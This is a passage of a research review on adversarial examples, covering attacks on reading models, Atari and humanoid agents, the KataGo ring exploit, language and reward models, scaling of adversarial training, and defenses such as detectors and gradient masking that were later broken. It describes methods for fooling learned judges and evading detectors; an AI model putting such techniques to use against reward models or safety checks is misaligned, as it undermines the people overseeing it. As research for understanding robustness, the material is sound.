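Jia and Liang tested 16 published models on SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, in which each answer is a phrase from the paragraph. They added one sentence to the end of each paragraph, using a set of rules that replaced some of the question's words and inserted a made-up answer. For example, the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and discarded any sentence that contradicted the right answer.

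The table gives F1 scores, which award partial credit when an answer overlaps with the correct one.

| | Original paragraph | One added sentence, chosen at random | The most damaging of up to five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 models | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

The middle column is the fairer comparison, because the last column counts only the worst of several attempts at the same question, and anyone will slip occasionally. With one random sentence, people lost about 3 points and the models lost about 29. A separate attack used a search to pick ten words without regard to grammar, which reduced the average score of four models to 6.7.

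Image classifiers are oversensitive to meaningless changes, but Jia and Liang thought the reading models they tested had the opposite weakness. They called these models "overstable" because the models treated a sentence that shared words with the question as if it answered the question. This looks more like shortcut learning than like the panda example. A random distracting sentence is also closer to distribution shift than to a worst-case search, because it is chosen without using the model's output. The gibberish attack is more like the attacks on images because it searched for inputs that fooled a particular model, although it transferred poorly. Word lists that cut one model's score to 7.6 left the other three between 54 and 61.

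Gradient-based attacks also work on text, even though words are discrete. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for a few words that would cause errors when placed in front of any input. Their method is essentially FGSM, except that it chooses words from a vocabulary instead of changing pixel values. A language network represents each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient can be used to estimate how much each replacement word would move the model towards the wrong answer. The search tries the most promising words and repeats this over batches of examples.

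Adding "zoning tapping fiennes" to positive film reviews lowered a model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. The search for these words excluded any that express an opinion. A similar search found words that fool models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. When the second sentence did follow, putting "nobody" in front of it cut accuracy from about 90% to at most 0.5% on three models, one of which had not been used in the search. "Nobody" is a slightly unfair example, because it can turn a statement into its denial. But "championship" cut accuracy to below 1% on the same three models, and it is hard to see how that word could change the right answer.

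Wallace and colleagues found that the triggers matched known biases in the training data, where certain words tend to accompany certain labels. These words therefore resemble the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described in photographs, except that people can see them.

### Agents that act

Huang and colleagues attacked agents that play Atari games. Changing each pixel by 0.001 of its range often cut an agent's score by half or more, although a change that small disappears when the picture is stored in 8 bits. In most games, the attacks also significantly harmed agents trained with a different algorithm. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos, 2017) reports that adversarial changes were about ten times as effective as random noise against such agents. But these agents all play from screen images, so their failures don't show that the fault extends beyond vision.

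Gleave and colleagues studied attacks on agents that don't use images, by an attacker who can't edit what the agents observe. In one of their games, a simulated humanoid tries to run past another that tries to block it. Each receives the positions and speeds of its own joints, the forces on them, and the positions of its opponent's joints. The attacker controls only the blocker's body. The researchers trained a blocker against a runner that was no longer learning, using less than 3% as many time steps as they had used to train the runner.

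The adversarial blocker never stands up. It lies on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched. This blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for an ordinary one. To check that its posture was responsible, the researchers gave the runner a constant, typical reading in place of the opponent's real position. The runner then beat the adversarial blocker in 99% of games, but its losses to the ordinary blocker rose to 78%. Unfamiliar behavior alone can't explain the result, because a blocker that lay limp or moved at random won less than 1% of games.

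The attack was less successful in sumo wrestling, where a player that falls over loses. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, which worked very well against one opponent but less well than ordinary play against two others. The attack did even worse when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies, whose position takes 15 numbers to describe instead of 24. Gleave and colleagues see this as support for the idea that high-dimensional inputs make models vulnerable. The comparison is weak because a four-legged robot is presumably also harder to topple.

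When the researchers retrained the runner against the adversarial blocker, the blocker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. A new blocker, trained against the retrained runner, won at least as often as the first had. But it won by tripping the runner, which is closer to ordinary good play, so the retraining may have removed some of the original weakness.

### A superhuman Go program

The simulated robots were not very skilled, so a more capable agent might still be robust. Wang and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and they capture a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses the network to explore possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much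 searching KataGo does for each move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits.

The researchers trained a second program by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo, and it learned only from its own moves. The program could query KataGo's network on any position but not see its parameters. It began by playing randomly against early, weak versions of KataGo and faced stronger ones as it improved.

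The first adversary exploited the scoring rules to win 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It led KataGo to pass when passing would end the game with the adversary ahead. The researchers blocked this by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games against the patched version, so the researchers trained another one.

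The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. A competent human would see the danger and defend the group, but KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, though it still loses to amateurs. Training the adversary took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

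One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since used ring attacks to beat several more leading programs. The adversary itself transferred weakly, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without further training.

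In these games, KataGo misjudges a position that people judge correctly, and a search designed to find such errors found this one. That part of the definition of an adversarial example carries over from images, although the games don't contain a small perturbation of an ordinary input.

### Why strength did not protect it

A Go program's strength, like a classifier's accuracy, is an average. It is measured over the opponents the program normally plays, so it can be very high even if one unusual opponent wins almost every game. KataGo's training might be expected to protect it from such opponents, because it learned by playing against itself, and any weakness that its copies could exploit would have made it lose games. In theory, an idealized form of self-play arrives at a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

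A program that trains through self-play has the same blind spots as the copy it plays against. If neither can attack a ring, misjudging rings loses the program no games, and training has nothing to correct. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suggest for this reason that self-play is the likely cause. Playing a single opponent with equal strength and identical reasoning may discourage exploration, so the program settles on a way of judging groups that works for the shapes it usually meets.

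KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it searched with 10 million visits per move, about 2,400 times as many as in the main test. A search that deep takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The search uses the same network to evaluate positions, so it corrects the network's mistake only when it reaches far enough ahead for the capture to become obvious.

### Attempts to repair it

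KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions where a ring attack was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against one of the improved networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits using a slightly different ring.

Tseng and colleagues then examined three repairs more thoroughly. They kept testing KataGo's official networks, which by then had received more than twice as much of this special training. They also ran nine rounds of adversarial training, in which an adversary learned to beat the program and the program then learned to beat that adversary. Finally, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer and trained it from scratch on its own games. The table shows how often new adversaries beat each version.

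| Version | Type of attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official network, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Official network, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Official network, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

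The "gift" attack was new. The adversary arranges the stones so that KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two of KataGo's stones. KataGo plays as if it could then take one stone back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture.

The repairs helped somewhat. After nine rounds, the program beat every earlier adversary in nearly all games, and the separately trained adversary that won 81% at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. However, that adversary had needed less than 5% of the computing power that went into the program. The ring attacks also differ only slightly by human standards, and a person who can defend against one can defend against the others. The program had to learn them more or less one at a time, which suggests it never learned the general idea of a ring in danger.

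The transformer result matters most for the narrow reading. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large groups. But the transformer, which had never trained on a convolutional network's games, had the same weakness. At 512 visits, it even lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo.

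Tseng and colleagues think that training on enough different attacks might solve the problem. Defending against any fixed attack took little computing power. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them.

### Language models and size

Language models with safety training have also proved vulnerable since 2023, as Howe, McKenzie and colleagues note in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024, final version 2025). Their own experiments tested whether larger models are harder to attack. They used two model families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion), mostly on classification tasks such as recognizing spam.

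Without adversarial training, larger models resisted attacks better on only some tasks. One attack on film-review classifiers succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, the attack was more successful against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no apparent difference on a task that compares the lengths of two words. Differences between sizes were generally smaller in the newer Qwen family.

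Adversarial training improved robustness at every model size. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computing power to reach a given level of robustness. Their robustness also transferred better than that of small models to an attack slightly different from the one used in training, but no model's robustness transferred reliably to attacks that differed more.

Howe and colleagues also compared the costs of attack and defense. Let C be the computing power spent on adversarial training and A the amount an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. In their spam experiments, A grew roughly as

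A ∝ Cᵏ, with k < 1.

If k were 0.5, for example, a defender who doubled C would force the attacker to spend only 1.4 times as much. The attacker therefore gained at every model size studied when both sides doubled their spending. But larger models started from a better position, and if that trend continues, attackers of very large models could eventually have to spend more than defenders. This extrapolates well beyond the sizes tested.

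Reward models, which score text by how much people would prefer it, are a real example of the learned judge in the general-misalignment argument. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares three from the same family, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, trained on 26 million human-preference comparisons. Attacks that insert a sentence into the text succeeded more often as the models grew, but the middle-sized model was the most robust overall. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a bigger and better reward model is not always more robust.

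### What remains of the narrow reading

Networks that take sound, text, joint positions or Go boards as input all make errors that people would not make, and a search can find those errors, so the fault is not limited to vision models. It is not limited to convolutional networks either, because DeepSpeech is recurrent and the transformer version of KataGo lost to the same kind of attack.

Explanations based on high-dimensional geometry do better. They fit speech well, since a recording gives the attacker thousands of values to adjust. But a single word can make a text classifier fail, and a Go player can only add one stone at a time, so adversarial examples do not require many tiny changes that add up. A more general version of the explanation, that any large space of possible inputs leaves room for rare errors, is still consistent with these cases.

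Anyone who attributes errors to too little data, or expects them to fade as models improve, has to account for a game-playing program that far surpassed people and still had a weakness that amateurs lack. Training on more games of the same kind evidently did not fix it. Training against more varied opponents might, but that would be a targeted remedy rather than a by-product of ordinary progress.

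The fault may lie in current training methods. The networks in these experiments all learned by gradient descent, either from a fixed set of examples or by playing against themselves or similar agents. Tseng and colleagues list alternatives they did not test, such as training against a varied population of opponents, or the methods that produced strong poker and Stratego programs by approximating unexploitable play. If one of these made a Go program robust, the fault would be general among today's systems but fixable. Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

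This evidence therefore considerably strengthens the claim that the problem extends beyond vision, but it also makes the general-misalignment interpretation less precise. The failures of a speech network that reacts to a faint hiss, a reading model that matches words and a Go program that misjudges rings of stones may not share a cause. In each case, though, training tested the system only on inputs from a limited source, and an attacker searched for failures outside it.

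## Predictions that scale, data or new architectures would remove the problem

People who expected adversarial examples to go away made two different predictions. One was that the problem would disappear as researchers built larger and more accurate models for reasons unrelated to attacks. So far, the problem has persisted in those models. The other was that adversarial training would work given enough data and large enough networks. This has partly come true, but each further gain takes much more data and computation than the last.

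### What ordinary progress did

The by-product prediction is easy to test because it concerns networks not trained to resist attacks. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard collection of strong attacks. It includes two ordinary networks for comparison. One correctly classifies 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and the other 76.52% of unaltered ImageNet pictures, but both score 0.00% under attack.

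These are fairly old designs, but newer ones do little better. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a broad comparison of image classifiers, reports that AutoAttack pushed nearly all models without adversarial training below 10% accuracy. The researchers used weaker attacks for their main comparison because AutoAttack left almost no differences between models to measure.

A network can improve and still score zero, though. If the typical perturbation needed to fool it had doubled from 1/255 to 2/255, it would still score zero on a test at 8/255. Ordinary progress may therefore have slightly reduced the fault, but it hasn't come close to removing it.

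### The record of adversarial training

The table shows the best robust accuracy published each year, next to the same network's standard accuracy. The budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. A dash means the leaderboard lists no new record that year.

| Year | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-10, standard | ImageNet, robust | ImageNet, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% | 87.1% | – | – |
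| 2019 | 59.5% | 89.7% | 29.2% | 62.6% |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 91.1% | 38.1% | 68.5% |
| 2021 | 66.6% | 92.2% | – | – |
| 2022 | – | – | 47.6% | 73.8% |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 93.3% | 59.7% | 78.6% |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 93.7% | – | – |
| 2025 | 75.0% | 95.8% | – | – |

The 2018 figure comes from an early edition of RobustBench and is for the network from Mądry's group. It is slightly below the 45.8% that the group measured, because AutoAttack is stronger than their PGD attack. The 2025 figure comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), in which Wu, Song and colleagues measured it themselves with AutoAttack. It is not on the leaderboard. The table leaves out a defense by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, whose published figures proved too high under stronger attacks.

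*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still listed the 2024 network first on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. The ImageNet figures are the best on the leaderboard, but better results may exist elsewhere.

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 22 points between 2018 and 2020, but by only 9 in the next five years. The slowdown came despite many attempts, as *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models on the leaderboard for this one dataset and perturbation budget. Standard accuracy, which is measured on unaltered pictures, also rose, so making networks more robust on photographs does not always make them less accurate. But robust models still have lower standard accuracy than the best ordinary networks, which classify almost every CIFAR-10 picture correctly.

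### More data

In 2018, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues gave a theoretical basis for the hope that more data would solve the problem, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They had found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network could correctly classify almost all of its training pictures under attack, but fewer than half of the test pictures. They argued that a robust classifier may need far more examples than an ordinary one, and proved this for a simple task.

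In that task, the inputs in each class follow a normal distribution, centered on θ for the first class and −θ for the second. Suppose each input has 10,000 values, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and the noise in each value has a standard deviation of 5. The learner estimates θ by reversing the sign of the training examples from the second class and then averaging all the examples. To classify a new input, it multiplies each value by the matching entry of the estimate and adds up the results. A positive total means the first class, and a negative total means the second.

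A single training example is enough for more than 99.9% standard accuracy. The estimate from one example is mostly noise, but its slight agreement with θ adds up over 10,000 values. For an input from the first class, the total averages about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550.

An attacker who shifts each value by 0.5, a tenth of the noise, can lower the total by 0.5 times the sum of the estimate's absolute values. With one example, those values average about 4.1, so the attack lowers the total by about 20,300 and nearly every answer is wrong. With ten examples, much of the noise averages out and the values shrink to about 1.5. The attack lowers the total by only about 7,500, and the classifier is right more than 99% of the time.

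Schmidt and colleagues proved that this need for data does not come from a poor choice of learning method. If the noise grows with the fourth root of the number of dimensions d, as in this example, one training example is enough for standard accuracy. But no method can be robust with fewer than roughly

ε²√d / log d

examples, up to a constant. The fault in this task is removable with data, but the amount required grows with the dimension. The result also depends on the task. In a second one, where every value is either +1 or −1, rounding the inputs removed the extra need for data. That may be part of the reason why MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, was easier to defend than CIFAR-10.

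Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues showed in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that the extra pictures do not need human labels. They used an ordinary network to label about 500,000 pictures similar to those in CIFAR-10, then trained a network adversarially on these and the original 50,000. According to Croce and colleagues, the resulting network has a robust accuracy of 59.5%. TRADES, a leading method from the same year that used only the original pictures, reached 53.1%.

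Since 2021, most of the gains on CIFAR-10 have come from training on pictures made by image generators. On the leaderboard, the robust accuracy of one architecture, WideResNet-70-16, was 57.1% in 2020 without extra pictures, 66.1% in 2021 with generated ones, and 70.7% in 2023 with pictures from a better generator. Other details of the training changed too, but Wu and colleagues varied only the share of generated pictures. Their vision transformer had a robust accuracy under PGD of 56.9% when it trained only on real pictures, 71.3% when half were generated, 73.8% when nine-tenths were, and 73.6% when all were. Its standard accuracy rose from 77.2% with only real pictures to 94.4% with nine-tenths generated.

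The prediction about data was therefore right about the direction of the effect. A generator trained only on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 pictures can produce most of this benefit. Such a generator adds no new observations, so the original pictures must have contained information that adversarial training could not extract directly. However, the remedy relies on the new pictures having reliable labels. A generator prompted for a frog nearly always produces one, but nobody has a comparable source of reliably labeled plans.

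### Larger networks

Mądry and colleagues found that small networks could not learn under adversarial training when larger ones could. Bubeck and Sellke gave a possible explanation in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). Their theorem concerns a model's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of distance between inputs. If this constant is small, a small perturbation to the input can change the output only slightly.

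Take n training examples with d values each, scaled so that a typical input has length 1, and suppose that the labels contain some noise. If a model with p parameters fits those labels more closely than the noise should allow, then, up to constants and logarithms,

Lip(f) ≥ √(nd / p).

A model can memorize n labels with about n parameters. But with p = n the bound is √d, or about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture, so the output can change from one answer to another over a small fraction of the picture's length. Lowering the bound to about 1 takes nd parameters, d times as many as memorization requires.

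For CIFAR-10's original training set, nd is about 50,000 × 3,072 ≈ 150 million. For ImageNet it is about 1.28 million × 150,528 ≈ 190 billion, roughly a thousand times the size of the top networks on the ImageNet leaderboard. Bubeck and Sellke noted that the real requirement may be lower, because photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests.

The law is only weak evidence that larger networks would remove the problem. It rules out a smooth fit below a certain size, but training may not find one above that size. Researchers have already trained CIFAR-10 networks with more than 150 million parameters, and these still fail on many attacked pictures. The generated pictures also increase n, which raises the minimum size further.

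Bartoldson and colleagues measured how much size and data help in practice. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures, and fitted the loss with a formula of the kind that researchers use for language models:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters and D the number of pictures. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E does not, so it sets a floor. The researchers also let B and E depend on how closely the generated pictures resembled real ones, since poor pictures raise the floor.

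The formula was useful within the range they had tested. It implied that the network holding the previous record was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. They used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million on more pictures, which raised robust accuracy from 70.7% to 71.6%. A larger network trained on 500 million pictures then set the 2024 record of 73.7%.

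Beyond that range, the formula has robust accuracy leveling off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips available in 2024. The exact figure is not very reliable, because it extrapolates to hundreds of millions of times the computation used for their record network. It also assumes their architecture and training method. They concluded that the field needs better algorithms and architectures, because scaling up the present ones is impractical.

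The ceiling is close to their estimate of human accuracy on the same attacked pictures, 90.46%. Both numbers would make sense if the attack changes what is shown in about a tenth of the pictures. But the human figure is a rough estimate, so the match could be a coincidence.

### New architectures

Capsule networks were an early candidate to replace convolutional networks. They group neurons into capsules that represent an object's parts and their positions, and the network recognizes the object only when the parts agree. In *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* (2018), Hinton, Sabour and Frosst reported that their network resisted attacks based on its own gradients far better than an ordinary convolutional network. Their network was not noticeably better against adversarial examples made for another network, which suggested that its gradients had merely become harder to use. A year later, Michels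 and colleagues tried a wider range of attacks in *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks* and fooled capsule networks as easily as convolutional ones.

Vision transformers raised similar hopes. Several groups reported in 2021 that transformers were more robust than convolutional networks, but they often compared models that differed in size, training data and training method. Later that year, Bai, Mei and colleagues compared the two under more equal conditions in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* and found that convolutional networks trained in the same way as transformers were just as robust against adversarial attacks.

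Later results with adversarial training support the same conclusion. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained both kinds of network on ImageNet with the same scheme. On the leaderboard, their medium-sized convolutional network has a robust accuracy of 56.1%, and a transformer of similar size has 54.7%. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues' smaller transformer reached 71.3% after the usual length of training, against 70.7% for a WideResNet with three times as many parameters. Most of the further rise to 75.0% came from a larger transformer and five times as much training. Wu and colleagues call this a 3.9-point improvement over the previous record, but they compare it with the 2023 record, and it is only 1.3 points above the network of Bartoldson and colleagues.

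Architecture therefore affects how efficiently adversarial training works, but no design has made it unnecessary.

CLIP was a bigger change, because it altered the training task as well. OpenAI trained it to match about 400 million internet pictures with their captions, rather than to sort pictures into fixed classes, and released it in 2021. Radford and colleagues found that it handled distribution shift much better than a ResNet-101 with the same 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet. On sketches of the same classes, CLIP scored 60.2% and the ResNet 25.2%.

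Fort showed in the year of CLIP's release that small perturbations still fool it, and Salvatore and colleagues found that it accepts nearly as wide a range of meaningless images as ordinary classifiers do. A model can thus become much more reliable under ordinary changes to images and remain fragile under attack, which is some evidence against the view that both weaknesses are one problem.

CLIP's training also introduced a new kind of error. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) reports that CLIP classified a Granny Smith apple correctly, but classified it as an iPod with 99.7% confidence once a piece of paper with the handwritten word "iPod" was stuck to it. A person can read the label too but still sees an apple, so this is an adversarial example in the sense that matters, even though the change is far larger than the usual limits on perturbations allow.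 Making one requires only pen and paper. CLIP had learned to read because text in a picture often matches the caption. Reading is a real ability, but CLIP used it here as a shortcut, and a network that could not read would not have made this mistake.

### What the remaining gap means

The best CIFAR-10 network classifies 95.8% of unaltered pictures correctly and 75.0% of attacked ones. Changing each color value by at most 3% therefore makes it misclassify more than a fifth of the pictures it otherwise gets right. On ImageNet, the share is about a quarter when the maximum change is half as large.

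Some of these may not be errors by human standards. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the pictures they judged no longer recognizable, their network's robust accuracy rose from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people rose from 90.5% to 96.5%. The gap between them stayed at about 17 points, so unrecognizable pictures do not explain it.

CIFAR-10 is also an easy test, with ten classes and tiny pictures. On CIFAR-100, which has pictures of the same size in 100 classes, Wu and colleagues' best network reached 82.5% standard accuracy but only 44.1% robust accuracy.

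Even a perfect score at 8/255 would be weak evidence of robustness to larger changes. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports results for a small network design with PGD training at several budgets. Robust accuracy was 47.0% at 8/255, 33.3% at 12/255, 22.3% at 16/255 and 11.5% at 32/255, where guessing would give 10%. Not all of this decline is a failure of the network, since larger perturbations also make more pictures hard for people to recognize, but measuring how steep it is requires scores at more than one budget.

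Robustness to small perturbations also does not carry over reliably to other changes. Croce and colleagues tested networks on images with dense fog. An ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, but the network of Carmon and colleagues, which was adversarially trained with half a million extra pictures, managed only 31.1%. The extra pictures therefore did not remove this familiar side effect of adversarial training.

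### Davis's judgment and the replies

Davis wrote *Ironing Out the Squiggles* in April 2024, when the CIFAR-10 record was about 71%. He thought the published experiments had made the 2018 disagreement easier to judge. He called himself inexpert but concluded that non-robust features and high-dimensional geometry mostly explain adversarial examples. He thought them "remediable by better (perhaps more compute-intensive) methods" and did not see them as an indictment of machine learning as a whole.

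Davis relied less on accuracy figures than on what successful attacks look like. When changes to an image are limited by Euclidean distance, an attacker can fool the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry's group only with changes that mean something to people, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4. Gaziv and colleagues attacked robust networks and produced pictures that similarly change what people see. Davis took this as a sign that robust networks detect much the same things as people do, though he noted that some meaningless specks remained in the altered digits.

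This is good evidence that adversarial training makes a network's errors more human, but people could still recognize most of the attacked pictures that the 2024 record network got wrong.

One commenter accepted that networks might be improving but thought the pace was too slow. Vision models had taken about a decade to come near human levels of shape bias, and other differences might remain. If the first very powerful AI systems learned slightly wrong values for a similar reason, a solution ten years later might come too late.

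Another commenter was not surprised that networks need so much data. Someone who saw 60 frames per second for 12 hours a day would have seen about 9.5 billion frames by the age of ten, compared with about 10 million pictures in ImageNet. On this view, networks are weak partly because they have seen so little. But data alone is unlikely to account for the difference, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and children do not see the worst-case perturbations that the best networks need in training.

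Another exchange was about whether robust classifiers are possible outside vision. One participant argued that many categories have no smooth boundary. Whether a business plan will be profitable, for instance, may depend on tiny details, so that profitable and unprofitable plans are mixed together at every scale. Someone replied that a function from plans to profits still exists. The worry is that a learned approximation of it could be accurate on normal plans and wrong on artificial ones. Both points can be true. If a small change makes a good plan bad, a model judging it should change its answer, and adversarial training that assumes the label stays the same would teach it the wrong one. The method that has worked best for photographs may therefore be unsuitable for such judgments, even with unlimited computing power.

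### Scoring the predictions of 2018

One of Christiano's two guesses in 2018 was that classifying every perturbed picture correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most natural pictures correctly. The evidence strongly supports this. Schmidt and colleagues proved a version of it for data, Bubeck and Sellke proved a related result for network size, and the most recent record-setting networks were trained on tens or hundreds of millions of generated pictures.

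Christiano's other guess was that adversarial training would probably succeed with enough of both. Robust accuracy has kept rising with scale, which fits that guess so far. If the 90% ceiling exists only because the attack spoils a tenth of the pictures, a network that reached it would count as a success. But no network has come near it, and reaching it is estimated to take far more resources than any project has. Christiano did not say how much would be enough, so his prediction is neither confirmed nor refuted.

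Yudkowsky predicted that when people were trying to build artificial general intelligence with machine learning, every competitive form of supervised learning by gradient descent would still have findable squiggles. Several companies now say they are trying to build it, and the prediction has held. A simple gradient search can still find errors in robust image networks within minutes, and a powerful intelligence could find them more easily. Robust networks are also not fully competitive. The best one on the ImageNet leaderboard has a standard accuracy of 78.6%, while the best ordinary models reach about 90%.

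He also claimed that no realistic amount of computing power would remove the squiggles. The estimate of 10³⁰ operations supports this claim if methods stay the same, but better generators and better-chosen network sizes have raised robust accuracy without a matching rise in computation. A new training method could make the estimate irrelevant.

Yudkowsky was right that the fault would still exist in practice today. His prediction was also safer, because a single successful attack supports it, while a failed attack shows only that one search found nothing. Christiano's more limited claim about small perturbations could still prove correct without contradicting Yudkowsky's prediction.

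## Defenses that were published and then broken

The rise in robust accuracy since 2018 came from adversarial training, which requires a lot of computation. Researchers have also published many defenses that require less, some with higher claimed robustness, but other researchers have since broken nearly all of them. In most cases the developers had attacked their own defense and found few errors. This history is evidence about how hard the fault is to remove and how much to trust a test that fails to find it.

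### Detectors

Some defenses try to detect and reject altered pictures rather than classify them correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers against attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first attacker doesn't know about the detector. The second knows how the defender built and trained it, but has to develop the attack on a copy trained on different data. The third has the detector itself, with all its parameters.

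Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their developers believed, even against an attacker who knew nothing about them. A fully informed attacker got past all ten. Five of the detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data.

Grosse and colleagues built a detector by adding an eleventh class, for adversarial examples, to a digit classifier. It caught 98.5% of the altered digits when the attacker didn't know about the detector. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the eleven-class network directly, they succeeded every time, and the average change they needed rose only from 2.05 to 2.26 in the Euclidean norm. An attacker who worked from a practice copy of the network succeeded 98% of the time.

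Another detector, by Hendrycks and Gimpel, relied on a real statistical difference between ordinary and altered digits. The difference arose because border pixels in MNIST are almost always blank, and attacks change them slightly. It did not appear on CIFAR-10. Even on MNIST, an attack could avoid detection by using only the patterns that vary most among ordinary digits.

The best of the ten detectors switched off some of the network's neurons at random, ran the network repeatedly, and rejected any picture on which the answers varied too much. It still caught 60% of the altered pictures in Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack. When they changed the quantity the attack optimized, 98% got through, so the first attack alone would have made the detector look much stronger than it was. On CIFAR-10, the alterations to the pictures had to be about five times as large as usual, though people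 still couldn't see them. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only detector they had not completely broken.

### Masked gradients

Attacks such as PGD find adversarial examples by following the network's gradients. They fail under gradient masking, which means that adversarial examples exist but the gradients don't help to find them.

The linear cat-or-dog classifier described earlier shows how easily this can happen. It gives a picture a score of +0.5 for "cat", and an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can lower the score to −0.46. Suppose a defender rounds every score to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to a pixel no longer changes the score, so the gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the picture as it was. Robust accuracy measured with FGSM now equals standard accuracy. But the old perturbation still works, since −0.46 rounds to −0.5 and the answer is still "dog". The attacker can find it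 just by calculating the gradient without the rounding step.

Few defenses are this crude, and *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats gradient masking as a matter of degree. But masking was very common. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses without mathematical proofs that were accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Seven masked their gradients. The paper's new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, under the conditions that each defense's developers had chosen.

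Some of the defenses processed the picture with a step that has no usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran the step as normal but calculated its gradient as if it were a smooth approximation of itself, or as if it did nothing. This works because a step meant to clean up a picture returns nearly the same picture. Other defenses made random changes to the picture or the network, so the attack averaged the gradient over many random draws. The developers of one randomized defense had dismissed such an attack as "computationally impossible".

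| Defense | Reported accuracy under attack | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10) | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding the picture from other pictures' patches, and similar steps (ImageNet) | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| Moving the picture towards more typical ones (CIFAR-10) | 46% | 9% |

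Thermometer encoding replaces each color value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Goodfellow helped develop it to break the near-linear behavior that he had blamed for adversarial examples. A network that combined it with adversarial training scored well below the 47% accuracy under attack that Athalye and colleagues measured for adversarial training alone. The attack used in training had been too weak, so the network never learned to resist stronger ones.

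An early warning sign was that adversarial examples made for a different network reduced this defense's accuracy to 67%, while a direct attack with full access left it at 80%. More access should never make an attack worse, so the direct attack must have been missing errors. Athalye and colleagues list other signs, such as a one-step attack that beats a many-step one, or random guessing that finds errors a gradient-based attack misses.

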